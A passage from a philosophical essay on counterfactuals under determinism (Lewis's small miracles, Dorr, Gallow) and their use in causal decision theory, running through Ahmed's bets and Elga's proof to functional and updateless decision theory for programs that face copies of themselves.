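This seems a serious drawback, because people rely on the past whenever they think about what would have happened. Suppose John always eats breakfast. If he had forgotten it this morning, he would have missed breakfast for the first time in months, but only if his earlier breakfasts would still have taken place. Dorr answers that people rely on large-scale facts, such as those about breakfasts and elections, and almost never on the exact positions of molecules. He thinks that if Vera had raised her hand, the past would have differed only microscopically from the actual past until shortly before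 the vote.

But are there any lawful worlds like that? Lewis doubted it in 1979, because small differences tend to grow into big ones.

Dorr points out that the deterministic theories physicists take seriously are continuous. This means that for any period and any margin of error, every initial state close enough to the actual one leads to a history that stays within that margin of ours for the whole period. So if the universe has a finite past, some worlds that obey our laws match ours as closely as we like right up to the vote. When differences grow over time, the initial difference just has to be smaller. If differences doubled every minute, for instance, a difference of one millimetre at the vote would have been less than a millionth of a millimetre twenty minutes earlier.

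Continuity does not show that Vera raises her hand in any of these worlds, so Dorr appeals to chaos, which had worried Lewis. In a chaotic system, states that start close together soon spread over a wide range. On a roulette wheel, for example, any range of starting conditions that is not microscopically small includes some that lead to each number. Dorr expects brains to be similar, because scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as a matter of chance. If he is right, then in some of the lawful worlds that stay very close to ours until a few seconds before the vote, Vera's neurons fire in a pattern that sends her hand up.

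The microscopic states that lead to a raised hand might still have bizarre pasts, as with Gretta's egg. Dorr's answer relies on his Independence Conjecture, that large-scale facts about the past and the future are approximately independent once we fix the present macrostate. A macrostate specifies things like the temperature, pressure and density in each small region, but not the states of individual molecules. Suppose that one in a thousand of the microscopic states compatible with the present macrostate leads to a raised hand. Then about one in a thousand of those that also have the right large-scale past does too.

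Dorr does not expect a proof of the conjecture soon, even for a toy model, but physicists derive extremely accurate equations from similar assumptions. If the conjecture is true, there are lawful worlds with our large-scale past in which puffs of air are about to type out *Hamlet* on somebody's keyboard. Dorr needs much less than the conjecture provides, since one suitable world would be enough.

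People usually don't have worlds like that in mind. If Fred tells Mary on the phone that he would hug her if he were there, he doesn't mean a world where a freak wind has carried him across the country, since that would leave him too shaken to hug anyone. So Dorr, like Lewis, has to let the past start to differ noticeably some time before the supposition comes true.

Sometimes the difference from actual history has to start very early. Consider "If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would have been left without a president", said when everyone in the line of succession was in the city. No comet was near Earth, so in a lawful world its path would have to differ from the actual one for weeks or years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming in time for an evacuation. Dorr suggests either accepting that the counterfactual is false or holding fixed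 only the large-scale history of the Earth. On the second option, odd arrangements of air molecules might keep the comet's light out of the telescopes, which is an elaborate interpretation of a casual remark. But Lewis has a similar problem, because a small miracle would also have to divert the comet long in advance.

Dorr's theory keeps the past approximately the same, which improves on some other theories without miracles. The philosophers of physics David Albert and Barry Loewer hold fixed only the present macrostate and, roughly, the macrostate at the beginning of the universe. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces. On their theory, as Dorr describes it, we should be confident that if Dorr had raised his arm, Atlantis would never have existed. Dorr avoids this result by also holding fixed the approximate history between those two times.

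Dorr denies that Vera, by raising her hand, would have caused changes at the beginning of the universe, because one thing can depend on another without being caused by it. Lewis cannot easily object, since he too thinks that the recent past would have been different. Only those who keep every detail of the past fixed right up to the act can consistently object. But Dorr was in his kitchen until noon yesterday. On their view, if he had started driving to Princeton at noon, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car, and would probably have crashed from the shock. Further miracles could remove the shock and the other traces of the jump, but they raise the same problem about causation. For example, they would have to erase him from a video of the kitchen filmed just before noon, although his failure to drive off at noon did not cause him to appear in it.

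### The glass of water

Dorr also has a positive argument. Suppose that Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, L, which is in fact true. He is debating Nancy, who wrongly believes that L has isolated exceptions, and nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. On Lewis's view, if somebody had, there would have been a small miracle, so L would have had an exception and Frank would have spent his career defending a falsehood. Kment's version has the same result, because L would still have been a law, but a false one.

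The example shows that the cost of Lewis's view goes beyond remarks about laws that only philosophers and scientists make. It also affects regret, since it seems irrational to wish you hadn't done something if you believe that things would otherwise have been worse. Suppose Frank cares more about being right about L than about anything else. Whenever he does something foolish, he can reflect that if he hadn't, his life's work would have been a mistake. Dorr remarks that accepting Lewis's view would then cure him of regret altogether, which is absurd. (If Frank used such counterfactuals to make decisions, they would also give him strange advice.)

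An equally good example about the past for Lewis's side would need someone who has devoted her career to a claim about the early universe which, together with L, rules out a glass of water on a particular lectern. The claim would have to give the distances between an enormous number of particles to an enormous number of decimal places, and no human being could formulate it, let alone defend it. She could only describe the early universe indirectly, as one whose exact state, together with L, entails that there is no glass on this lectern during this debate. On Dorr's view, giving her a glass of water would have made her career a mistake, but that is not so odd if she has staked her career on this particular lectern.

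Dorr's argument depends on the laws being simple enough for people to believe and care about, and on the exact past being far too complicated for that. He recognises that this is only contingently true, but it is probably true of our world if determinism holds. The argument therefore favours his view in realistic cases, but it doesn't prove that the past, rather than the laws, would always have to be different.

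### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow thinks that *Same laws* and *Same start* are both true of what he calls causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed everything that the supposition does not causally influence. He evaluates them with structural equations, which state how some quantities causally determine others. Suppose someone offers you a one-dollar bet that a coin will land heads. You decline, and it lands heads. A small model of this is:

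- B = 0 (you don't bet; 1 would mean that you do)
- H = 1 (the coin lands heads; −1 would mean tails)
- W := B × H (your winnings in dollars)

The sign ":=" works in one direction only, so the bet and the coin determine the winnings but the winnings don't determine them. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, change B to 1, leave H alone, and calculate W again. It comes to 1 × 1 = 1, so you would have won a dollar. This is the verdict that Morgenbesser's example calls for. (If the quantity you want to change has an equation of its own, you delete that equation first.)

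An even simpler model is enough for Vera's case. It has two quantities, whether she raises her hand and whether there is a miracle. If neither influences the other, no equation connects them, so changing the first to "yes" leaves the second at "no", which gives *Same laws*. A separate model, with her hand and the initial conditions, gives *Same start* in the same way.

Gallow has to show that these two models are correct, and he does so by looking at worlds that are not too different from ours. If the position of Vera's hand influenced whether there is a miracle, then in those worlds it would have to determine, perhaps together with other factors, whether there is one. Suppose the nearby worlds contain small miracles, as Lewis thinks. Then in some of them Vera keeps her hand down in a slightly different way and there is a miracle. In the actual world she also keeps it down, and there is none.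 So the position of her hand doesn't determine whether there is a miracle, and adding other factors doesn't help, because the same comparison applies to them. Now suppose the nearby worlds are lawful, as Dorr thinks. Then there is no miracle whatever she does, so her hand makes no difference. Her hand has no influence in either case, so Gallow doesn't need to settle the dispute between Lewis and Dorr.

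No correct model contains her hand, the miracle and the initial conditions together. Gallow requires the quantities in a model to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values must be possible. A raised hand with the actual initial conditions and no miracle is impossible. This is why *Joint consequences* fails. If she had raised her hand, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same, but we cannot combine these to conclude that her hand would have stayed down.

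Gallow has a reason for the rule apart from this puzzle. Suppose a die lands on 5, which is both high (above 3) and odd. If we treated "high" and "odd" as separate quantities in one model, we would have to accept either that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it had not landed odd. Neither claim seems true.

But the rule also prevents his theory from giving any verdict on "If Vera had raised her hand, either there would have been a miracle or the initial conditions would have been different." This is awkward because the sentence seems plainly true. If she had raised her hand, she would have raised it, and under deterministic laws her raising it entails either a miracle or different initial conditions. Gallow says he is not sure how, or whether, to extend the theory to such sentences.

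He is also unsure whether a person has any control over the laws and the initial conditions both being as they actually are. Each seems to be outside anyone's control, but it doesn't follow that the combination is. Gallow illustrates this with an example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson. You could have flipped a coin but didn't. You had no control over whether it failed to land heads, since flipping it would not have guaranteed heads, and the same goes for tails. But you did have control over whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because you could have flipped it. Dorr points out that the example works only if there is no fact about which way the coin would have landed.

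### Does the answer depend on the conversation?

Lewis and Dorr both set aside backtracking counterfactuals but disagree about how the rest work. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that no general rule covers these remaining counterfactuals. They consider only suppositions compatible with the actual laws and with at least an early part of the actual past, so that neither side can dismiss their examples as irrelevant.

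One example is Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel. It is natural to say that if he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel, the speed of light would have been slightly higher. The supposition breaks no law of nature, since he could have made a mistake. But read this way, the counterfactual leads to a world where light always travels at a different speed, which is far more than a small miracle.

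Holguín and Teitel take another example from Randall Munroe's book *What If?*, which asks what would happen if a pitcher threw a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. Munroe assumes that the ball gets up to speed by magic and then follows normal physics, and works out that the explosion would flatten everything within about a mile. In some lawful worlds, an incredible coincidence among particles accelerates the ball, but his readers aren't thinking of those worlds, so Dorr's rule seems to fail here. Someone who can throw at 40 miles per hour might also say, playfully, that a ball thrown from New York towards Los Angeles would take about 70 hours to arrive. That ignores gravity and air resistance for the whole journey, so it doesn't fit Lewis's rule either. And people who say that Caesar might have used catapults if he had been in command in the Korean War rarely care how he got there, or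 whether it took a miracle.

A defender of either rule could say that the remark about the 70 hours is false, since the speaker would take it back as soon as someone mentioned gravity. Holguín and Teitel reply that people also take back true remarks when challenged like this. Someone who says that everyone is at the meeting, meaning everyone in the department, will have to rephrase if a pedant objects that Obama isn't there. The remark was still true until the pedant changed what "everyone" covered. Their reply seems right, and it makes it hard to treat all their examples as mistakes.

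A better defence is to restrict the rules to conversations about what to do. A man at a tenth-floor window may truly say that if he jumped, it would only be because somebody had put up a safety net, but this gives him no reason to jump. Similarly, a physicist could not change the speed of light by choosing a faster wheel. Holguín and Teitel agree that this restriction is interesting, but they don't think it makes either rule work. They accept Dorr's argument about Frank, and add a parallel case about Lavinia, who believes that the actual history of the world is the best possible one and cares more about its being exactly as it is than about anything else. On Dorr's view, if she did anything other than what she actually does, that history would have been different. So whatever she expects to do will seem to her the best option, however silly it is.

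Lavinia's concern is much stranger than Frank's, since it extends to the position of every particle. Dorr could say that someone who cares about that should expect odd results. But Holguín and Teitel are right that her preferences don't look irrational, and that it would be absurd for her to make decisions in this way. One conclusion they suggest is that ordinary counterfactuals are only an approximate guide to the facts that matter for decisions. A theory of rational choice would then have to specify independently what an agent should hold fixed, and we could judge the proposals of Lewis, Dorr and Gallow by the advice they lead to.

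## Do miracle counterfactuals give good advice to someone deciding?

Causal decision theory turns counterfactuals directly into advice, so it is the natural place to test Lewis's small miracles against the alternatives. The formula that scored Vera's options before the vote goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. If we split each outcome into an act A and a state of the world N, it becomes

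U(A) = Σ P(A □→ N) · V(A and N).

The sum now runs over a list of states, exactly one of which is true.

Closeness enters through the arrow. The agent's confidence that N would be true if she did A is her confidence that N is true in the closest worlds where she does A, so the advice can change with the ranking of worlds. Lewis's own version, from 1981, has the same structure but puts the counterfactuals elsewhere:

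U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(the outcome of A if K is true).

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, point out that the two formulas agree if each K is a list of counterfactuals, which is how Lewis naturally reads it. But the second formula also allows other readings, and they use one.

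### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two bets that seem to show causal decision theory going badly wrong for anyone who believes in determinism. He set out one of them in a draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010). Vera can play the part of his bettor. A bookmaker offers her two bets on the following proposition, which we can call Down:

*The state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, entails that Vera now keeps her hand down.*

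"The actual world" always refers to our world here, even when we ask whether Down is true in another world. So whether Down is true in a world depends only on what that world was like on that day, not on whether our laws hold there.

If Vera raises her hand, she bets $1 on Down to win $10. If she keeps it down, she bets $10 on Down to win $1.

| | Down is true | Down is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
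| Keep hand down | $1 | −$10 |

Suppose her confidence in Down is p, and hold the past fixed, as Lewis does. The closest worlds where she raises her hand and the closest worlds where she doesn't had the same Christmas Day, so Down is true in both or in neither. The values are

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
U(keep down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Raising her hand comes out $9 better, whatever p is. But Vera believes in determinism, so she knows that Down is true if and only if she keeps her hand down. She can be sure of losing $1 each time she takes the bet and raises her hand, and of winning $1 each time she takes it and doesn't.

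If we hold the laws fixed instead, as Dorr does, the problem disappears. If Vera had raised her hand, the distant past would have been one that led to her raising it, and Down would have been false. Raising her hand is then worth −$1, and keeping it down is worth $1.

Ahmed redescribes the bet for someone who uses miracle counterfactuals to decide. In every world that person considers, raising her hand wins $10 if something breaks the actual laws and loses $1 if nothing does. Raising her hand is therefore a bet at 10 to 1 against the laws of nature, and Vera is certain that they hold.

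A defender of causal decision theory might answer that Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, already raised this difficulty. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take an open box containing $1,000 as well. Causal decision theory says to take both, because the money is already there or not, and people who do usually leave with less than people who take only the closed box. Many philosophers accept that result. Ahmed replies that everyone he tried his bet on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred to keep the hand down, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory must agree. He adds that Newcomb's problem needs an agent who believes in a fantastic predictor, whereas plenty of sensible people are determinists.

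His poll is informal, but he seems to be right about the bet. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, taking both boxes might get you $1,001,000, but Vera knows that nobody who raises a hand ever wins $10.

### A bet on the laws

Ahmed published his other case in *Causal Decision Theory* (2013). As Williamson and Sandgren tell it, a scientist is writing a paper on whether a certain system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. Her evidence for L is overwhelming, and only the conclusion is left to write. She cares only about getting it right.

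| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Surely she should endorse L. To apply the formula while holding the past fixed, suppose she is 99% confident of L and, independently, 90% confident that she will endorse it.

- *L is true and she will endorse it (0.891).* Endorsing wins. But if she had denied L, there would have been a small miracle, L would have been false, and denying it would have won too.
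- *L is true and she will deny it (0.099).* Denying loses. If she had endorsed L, that would also have taken a miracle, so endorsing would have lost as well.
- *L is false (0.01).* To keep things simple, assume that L would be false whatever she wrote. Then only denying wins.

Endorsing L is worth 0.891 and denying it is worth 0.901. Her 99% confidence in L counts equally for both options, and the remaining 1% favours denial. Denial can never score lower, whatever the exact numbers, because Ahmed's argument shows that whenever endorsing L would win, denying it would win too. This is the same problem as Frank's glass of water, except that it now affects what someone should do as well as what they should regret.

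Holding the laws fixed gives the sensible answer. Whether L is true then doesn't depend on what she writes, so endorsing it is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

Lewis's ranking therefore fails in both cases and Dorr's succeeds in both. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz observes that Dorr's counterfactuals give exactly the recommendations Ahmed wants. But this success depends on how Ahmed worded the bets. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment changes the first bet so that it concerns the *actual* state of the world yesterday together with *whatever* laws hold. If we keep the laws fixed, that proposition has the same truth value whether or not Vera raises her hand, so raising it again comes out $9 better, even though it is still certain to lose her $1.

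Gallow has a simpler case. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the initial conditions of the universe were c. Bet a pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. On Dorr's view, if you had chosen the other bet, the initial conditions would have been different. So if you take a, you get $10 but would have got $11 from b. If you take b, you get $1 but would have got nothing from a. Either way, the view implies that b is better by $1, though you know that a pays $10 and b pays $1.

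| Bet | Sensible choice | Hold the past fixed | Hold the laws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's, on the past | Keep hand down | Raise hand | Keep hand down |
| Ahmed's, on the laws | Endorse L | Deny L | Endorse L |
| Gallow's, on the initial conditions | a | a | b |

Dorr thinks such preferences about the exact past are too eccentric for anyone to trust their intuitions about them. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a correct theory never recommends something irrational, however strange the case, and that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too. Suspicion of odd examples is reasonable when the verdict is unclear, but here the verdict is clear because the choice is between a certain $10 and a certain $1.

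### Can an agent hold both fixed?

Schwarz notes in *Decision-making under determinism* that if we held both the past and the laws fixed, the act could not vary. We would otherwise want to hold both fixed, since nobody can affect either.

Toby Solomon presents this as a problem about predetermination. He thinks that if you are certain you have no influence over something, supposing that you do one thing or another should leave its probability unchanged. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a confident determinist cannot meet this requirement for both the past and the laws. Let L be some deterministic laws, and let Up be the proposition that the past was one that would lead, under L, to Vera's raising her hand. The requirement is that L keeps the same probability d, and Up the same probability u, whichever act she supposes. If she raises her hand and L is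 true, then Up is true, so d cannot be greater than u. If she keeps it down and L is true, then Up is false, so d cannot be greater than 1 − u. Both limits can hold only if d is at most one half.

Williamson and Sandgren count Solomon among those who conclude that a person has to reject determinism while deliberating. This view keeps the past and the laws fixed, but it gives a determinist no advice about either of Ahmed's bets unless she first gives up her belief in determinism. Ahmed objects to this kind of response in general, because decision theory is supposed to apply to the choices people actually face, whatever physicists discover about them.

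Elga also gives a more damaging proof, which assumes only two verdicts. One is that the scientist should endorse L. The other concerns a version of Newcomb's problem where Vera gets a large prize if Up is true and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. Vera can't influence the past, but she can get the bonus, so a causal decision theorist should want her to keep her hand down.

Elga shows that no theory can deliver both verdicts if it values an act by supposing it and averaging over what might then be the case. R(X) is the probability of X on the supposition that Vera raises her hand, and S(X) is its probability on the supposition that she keeps her hand down. Vera endorses L by raising her hand and denies L by keeping it down.

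1. Endorsing L has to beat denying it, so R(L) is greater than S(not L).
2. The bonus has to decide the Newcomb case however small it is beside the prize. So supposing a raised hand must not make Up any likelier, and R(Up) is at most S(Up).
3. If she raises her hand, L can be true only if Up is, so R(L) is at most R(Up).
4. If her hand stays down and Up is true, L must be false, so S(Up) is at most S(not L).

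Together these give

S(not L) < R(L) ≤ R(Up) ≤ S(Up) ≤ S(not L),

which makes S(not L) smaller than itself. The proof covers Gibbard and Harper's theory with any ranking of worlds, so searching for a better ranking won't help. Elga, a causal decision theorist, would like the laws fixed in one bet and the past fixed in the other, and he does not choose which demand to give up. He mentions the idea of letting the agent suppose differently in different decisions, but nobody has said how this would work for a decision that combines the two bets.

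### Refusing the bet, or crossing out part of it

James Joyce replied to Ahmed in 2016 that the bet on the past is not a real decision. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, report his reason as being that an agent who divides up the possibilities so that each one entails an act is finding out what she will do, not choosing. Even if determinism is true, she can still decide whether to take an umbrella by considering rain and no rain, because neither settles what she does. But Ahmed's payoffs depend on Down, which does settle what Vera does, so on Joyce's view there is nothing that she ought to do. This reason doesn't extend to the bet on the laws, since neither the truth nor the falsity of L settles what the scientist will write. If the truth and falsity of L are the fixed states, she should endorse L.

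Sandgren and Williamson test the reply with a choice among three acts. The past is in one of three states, and each state rules out one act and leaves the other two open.

| | Rules out act 1 | Rules out act 2 | Rules out act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This is a real choice even by Joyce's standard, because every state leaves two acts open. Act 1 wins its prize of 100 only in the state where nobody can lawfully perform it, so it is certain to pay nothing, while the other two acts are certain to pay 10. But causal decision theory recommends act 1 to anyone who is confident enough of the first state. The reply that there is no decision doesn't help here, so the agent needs a reason to ignore the 100.

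Their own theory, selective causal decision theory, supplies one. Before calculating, the agent crosses out, for each act, every outcome she knows would break the actual laws, and then rescales her confidence in the remaining states. If Vera raises her hand while Down is true, something has broken a law, so she crosses out the $10, which leaves a certain loss of $1. Crossing out the $10 loss for keeping her hand down leaves a certain gain of $1. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows of no outcome that would break a law, so she crosses out nothing and takes both boxes.

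Ahmed had considered crossing out those cells but said that a causal decision theorist can't, because the formula gives the cells positive weight. That is true of the unmodified formula, but Sandgren and Williamson keep the counterfactual calculation and restrict only its inputs, which seems a modest change.

The theory alone doesn't help the scientist, since she doesn't know which of her four outcomes would break a law. Williamson and Sandgren therefore change the dependency hypotheses. One way is to admit impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are the same as ours and she still acts differently. The other is to interpret her claim as one about the actual world. If L is true here, then "the actual world obeys L" would still have been true if she had denied L, even though a miracle would have occurred. On either approach, the only dependency hypotheses are that L is true and that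 L is false, so she should endorse L.

The two repairs can be combined, and both are needed. Suppose a friend proves to the scientist that L, if true, determines that she will not endorse it. Once L is a fixed state, ordinary causal decision theory still recommends endorsing it, though she could then be right only by violating L. Selective theory excludes that outcome and recommends denying L. The combined theory holds both the past and the laws fixed, and it recommends that Vera keep her hand down and that the scientist endorse L in the original case.

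The theory's weak point is the word "knows". Suppose Vera is 99% sure, rather than certain, that Down would determine that her hand is lowered and that Down's falsity would determine that it is raised. If she may cross out only violations she is certain of, she crosses out nothing, and the theory recommends raising her hand after all. It is uncomfortable for a 1% doubt to reverse the theory's advice. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold. Sandgren and Williamson don't commit to either option.

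Kment avoids the sudden reversal. He says the agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. To evaluate raising her hand, Vera assumes that the past and the laws allow her to raise it. Since she is a determinist, she concludes that they lead to her raising it, so Down is false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, keeping her hand down wins $1. For the bet on the laws, Kment agrees that the scientist should endorse L in some versions of the case, but argues that this is not true in all of them.

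Kment's theory mixes evidential and causal decision theory. To the extent that an agent thinks facts outside her influence determine her act, she should follow evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. To the extent that she thinks they don't, she should follow causal decision theory. A small doubt about determinism therefore makes only a small difference. The drawback is that Kment disagrees with causal decision theory in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and has to restrict the principle that you should take an option that is better whichever state obtains. That principle led many people to become causal decision theorists.

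### Does it help to drop causes or miracles?

Brian Hedden has proposed a counterfactual decision theory, which ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them, whether or not the acts would cause it. One of Kment's examples shows the theory's appeal. If you press a button, the world will improve tomorrow, but if you don't, Mary will certainly press hers and the world will improve just the same. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it because the improvement would happen anyway.

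Gallow replies in *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* that the classic theories, including Lewis's, were already about counterfactuals. Whoever is right about the label, a theory of this kind needs a ranking of worlds before it can give advice about Ahmed's bets. With Lewis's ranking, it holds the past fixed, advises Vera to raise her hand and permits the scientist to deny L. With Dorr's, it holds the laws fixed and gives the opposite advice in both cases. A defender could accept the results of Lewis's ranking on the ground that the scientist's choice has counterfactual, though not causal, influence over the laws, but that would not make L any less likely to be true.

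Gallow's structural equations look more promising, since one model holds the past fixed and another holds the laws fixed. Suppose you can bet that there is a miracle. Let B be 1 if you bet, M be 1 if there is a miracle and W be 1 if you win, with W := B × M. In fact B and M are both 0. If we change B to 1 and leave M at 0, W is still 0, so you would have lost.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz asks why we may hold M fixed when we change B. If Lewis is right about closeness, the closest worlds where you bet contain a miracle, while the actual world, where you don't bet, contains none. That suggests a second equation, M := B, which the model omits. If we include it, setting B to 1 also sets M to 1, and you win.

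Gallow replies, as he did about Vera's hand, that some nearby worlds where you decline the bet also contain miracles. Schwarz answers that the actual world is surely closer to itself than any of those worlds are, and that it is the only one we should consider when asking what would happen if you declined. So "nearby" must mean something other than similar, and he thinks Gallow hasn't explained what. In a comment on the post, Gallow gives a reason for looking beyond the actual world. If a quantity took a certain value only in the actual world, and we looked only at that world to see how things are, every other quantity would appear to determine it.

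This is a good reason to consult several worlds, but it doesn't settle which ones. Schwarz also has an example where the past seems to depend on the bet even under Gallow's rules. Suppose the laws contain a constant that is 1 but could have been 0. With the actual initial conditions, a value of 0 would have led to a history where a certain battle never took place and you now bet that it didn't. A model can include your bet, the initial conditions and the general form of the laws, because that form leaves the constant open, so every combination is possible. Schwarz argues that, in this model, you would have won if you had bet that the battle never happened.

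He also finds a problem with combined bets. Under Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet that there are no miracles, and also a bet that the initial conditions were what they were. But, as with Vera's hand, the theory gives no verdict on a single bet that depends on both.

### True counterfactuals that are no reason to act

In most decisions, the miracle doesn't affect what the agent stands to gain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can imagine a few neurons firing differently to start the act, with no change in the rain. Ahmed's bets make the payoff depend on the miracle itself, or on a past that could accompany the act only if a miracle occurred. On Lewis's ranking, the breach of law then counts as one of the things the agent could get by acting.

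This doesn't show that Lewis was wrong about what people mean. It may be true that if Vera had raised her hand, Down would still have been true and she would have won $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that such a counterfactual can be true and deny only that it gives her a reason to raise her hand.

Williamson and Sandgren make the same point without physics, using another bet. It costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't, but you collect only by taking it. As in Down, "actually" always refers to this world. Suppose you are going to turn the bet down. If you took it, you would win $100, because it would still be true that in this world you didn't take it. So if you think you are unlikely to bet, the standard formula favors taking it, and when you do, you lose $10.

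An agent who uses small miracles to imagine her options therefore needs a rule for ignoring some of the resulting counterfactuals when she decides. Selective theory has such a rule, but it gives clear guidance only when the agent is certain which outcomes her world rules out. Holguín and Teitel suggest that rational choice needs its own account of what to hold fixed, which seems right, at least for bets like these.

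## Why might a physical miracle be too little for an agent that is a known program?

Vera's bets go wrong because a bookmaker has tied her winnings to a past that determines what she does. This rarely happens to people, but a program can face a similar problem more easily, because anyone with its code can copy it.

Lewis's recipe works on a single computer much as it does on Vera. Given the input 91, the program tries to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, finds that 7 leaves no remainder, and stores a 0 to record that 91 is not prime. It then reads the stored digit, prints "5" and takes the five-dollar note. In the closest world where the machine prints "10", everything matches actual history until just after the machine stores the digit. Then one transistor changes state in violation of the actual laws of nature, the 0 becomes a 1, and everything afterwards follows those laws.

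The world with the miracle contains no contradiction, because A() is still 5 there and the machine has only malfunctioned. This does no harm in the banknote example, where the note the machine gets depends only on what it prints. The miracle correctly implies that if the machine had printed "10", it would have had ten dollars. The difference between the physical output and A() matters only when something else in the world also depends on A().

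In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, though a cosmic ray might have struck one of them. Suppose the first calculator had shown 7337. If a small miracle in its circuits had caused this, the second would still have shown 7336, but if the sum itself had been 7337, both would have shown 7337.

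### Playing against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma to show how this can affect a decision. Two machines in separate rooms run the same deterministic program on the same input. Each knows that the other is identical, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. A() is now "cooperate" or "defect", and one machine's payoffs are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
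|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent imagines its options with the help of small miracles in its own circuits. These leave the other machine alone, so the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same for both options. Cooperating is worth

2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p,

and defecting is worth

3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. But if the agent imagines a different value of A(), both machines change. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate.

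The two calculations disagree because the first uses the payoffs of 3 and 0, which never occur while both machines work properly. If the program in fact cooperates, a miracle would let one machine defect and collect 3, but only because that machine malfunctioned and its copy did not. That payoff of 3 is rather like the $10 that Vera would win by raising her hand.

Soares and Fallenstein think the copy can be imperfect. They imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers make the move they expect from the agent, and the agent assumes they are equally accurate whichever move it makes, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance that both make the same move is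 above 75%.

### Where the idea came from

Soares and Fallenstein credit the idea of varying the algorithm's output and not just the hardware's to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently. They describe it as one of two insights behind Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. But in a shorter version of their paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), they credit Dai and Yudkowsky instead.

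In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks what would follow if a program S, given a certain input, returned one output rather than another. Any program that uses S as a subroutine would receive that output. The same would be true, in effect, of a program that uses a differently written subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S running inside it, so the agent can choose its output by asking how the universe would then run. He leaves open how the agent should work this out, and assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that can do so.

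Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, also treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which several physical processes may share. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he argues that causal decision theory goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it cuts the link between the agent's act and its source code, even though the predictor's guess still depends on that code. The miracle in the transistor also cuts the link between act and code.

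Spohn recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that a causal decision theorist should take only the closed one. He distinguishes the act of taking a box from the state of mind that produces it. If you were already committed to taking one box when the predictor studied you, your commitment caused both the prediction and your act. These causal links are all ordinary, and a small miracle could change the commitment if it happened early enough. Spohn admits it sounds strange to say that someone was committed all along without ever having thought about the matter. His proposal doesn't require anyone to suppose a mathematical falsehood, so the credit in the shorter paper seems more accurate.

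### Could a physical change do the same work?

Following Spohn's example, we could have the miracle alter the original code before it is copied. Both machines would then inherit the change, and both could cooperate. But Lewis's ranking wouldn't choose this world, because a later miracle preserves more of actual history. The machines would also be running a different program, and the question was what would happen if the actual program gave a different answer.

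Yudkowsky and Soares find that an agent gains nothing by asking "What if I used a different program?" If a predictor has studied the actual program, the agent has to imagine the prediction changing too, as though the actual program behaved like the replacement, which is the impossible supposition again. A change to the code before the predictor studied it would avoid this, but it wouldn't help if two programs performed the same calculation and had no common origin. They imagine humans and aliens on different sides of the universe who independently build calculators that perform the same calculation. A change to one species' history wouldn't affect the other's calculator.

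We could instead suppose that a transistor flips in each machine, so that both cooperate. This is possible, but other copies may run on different hardware, and somebody may be working through the code on paper. For all of these to go wrong together, the laws of nature would have to fail in circuits, neurons and perhaps pencil marks, which is a big miracle in Lewis's sense. The agent would also need a list of the processes to include. Dai's examples suggest that the list could be long, since it has to cover programs that look nothing like S. To write the list, the agent would already have to know what depends on A().

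### Why the transistor may be enough

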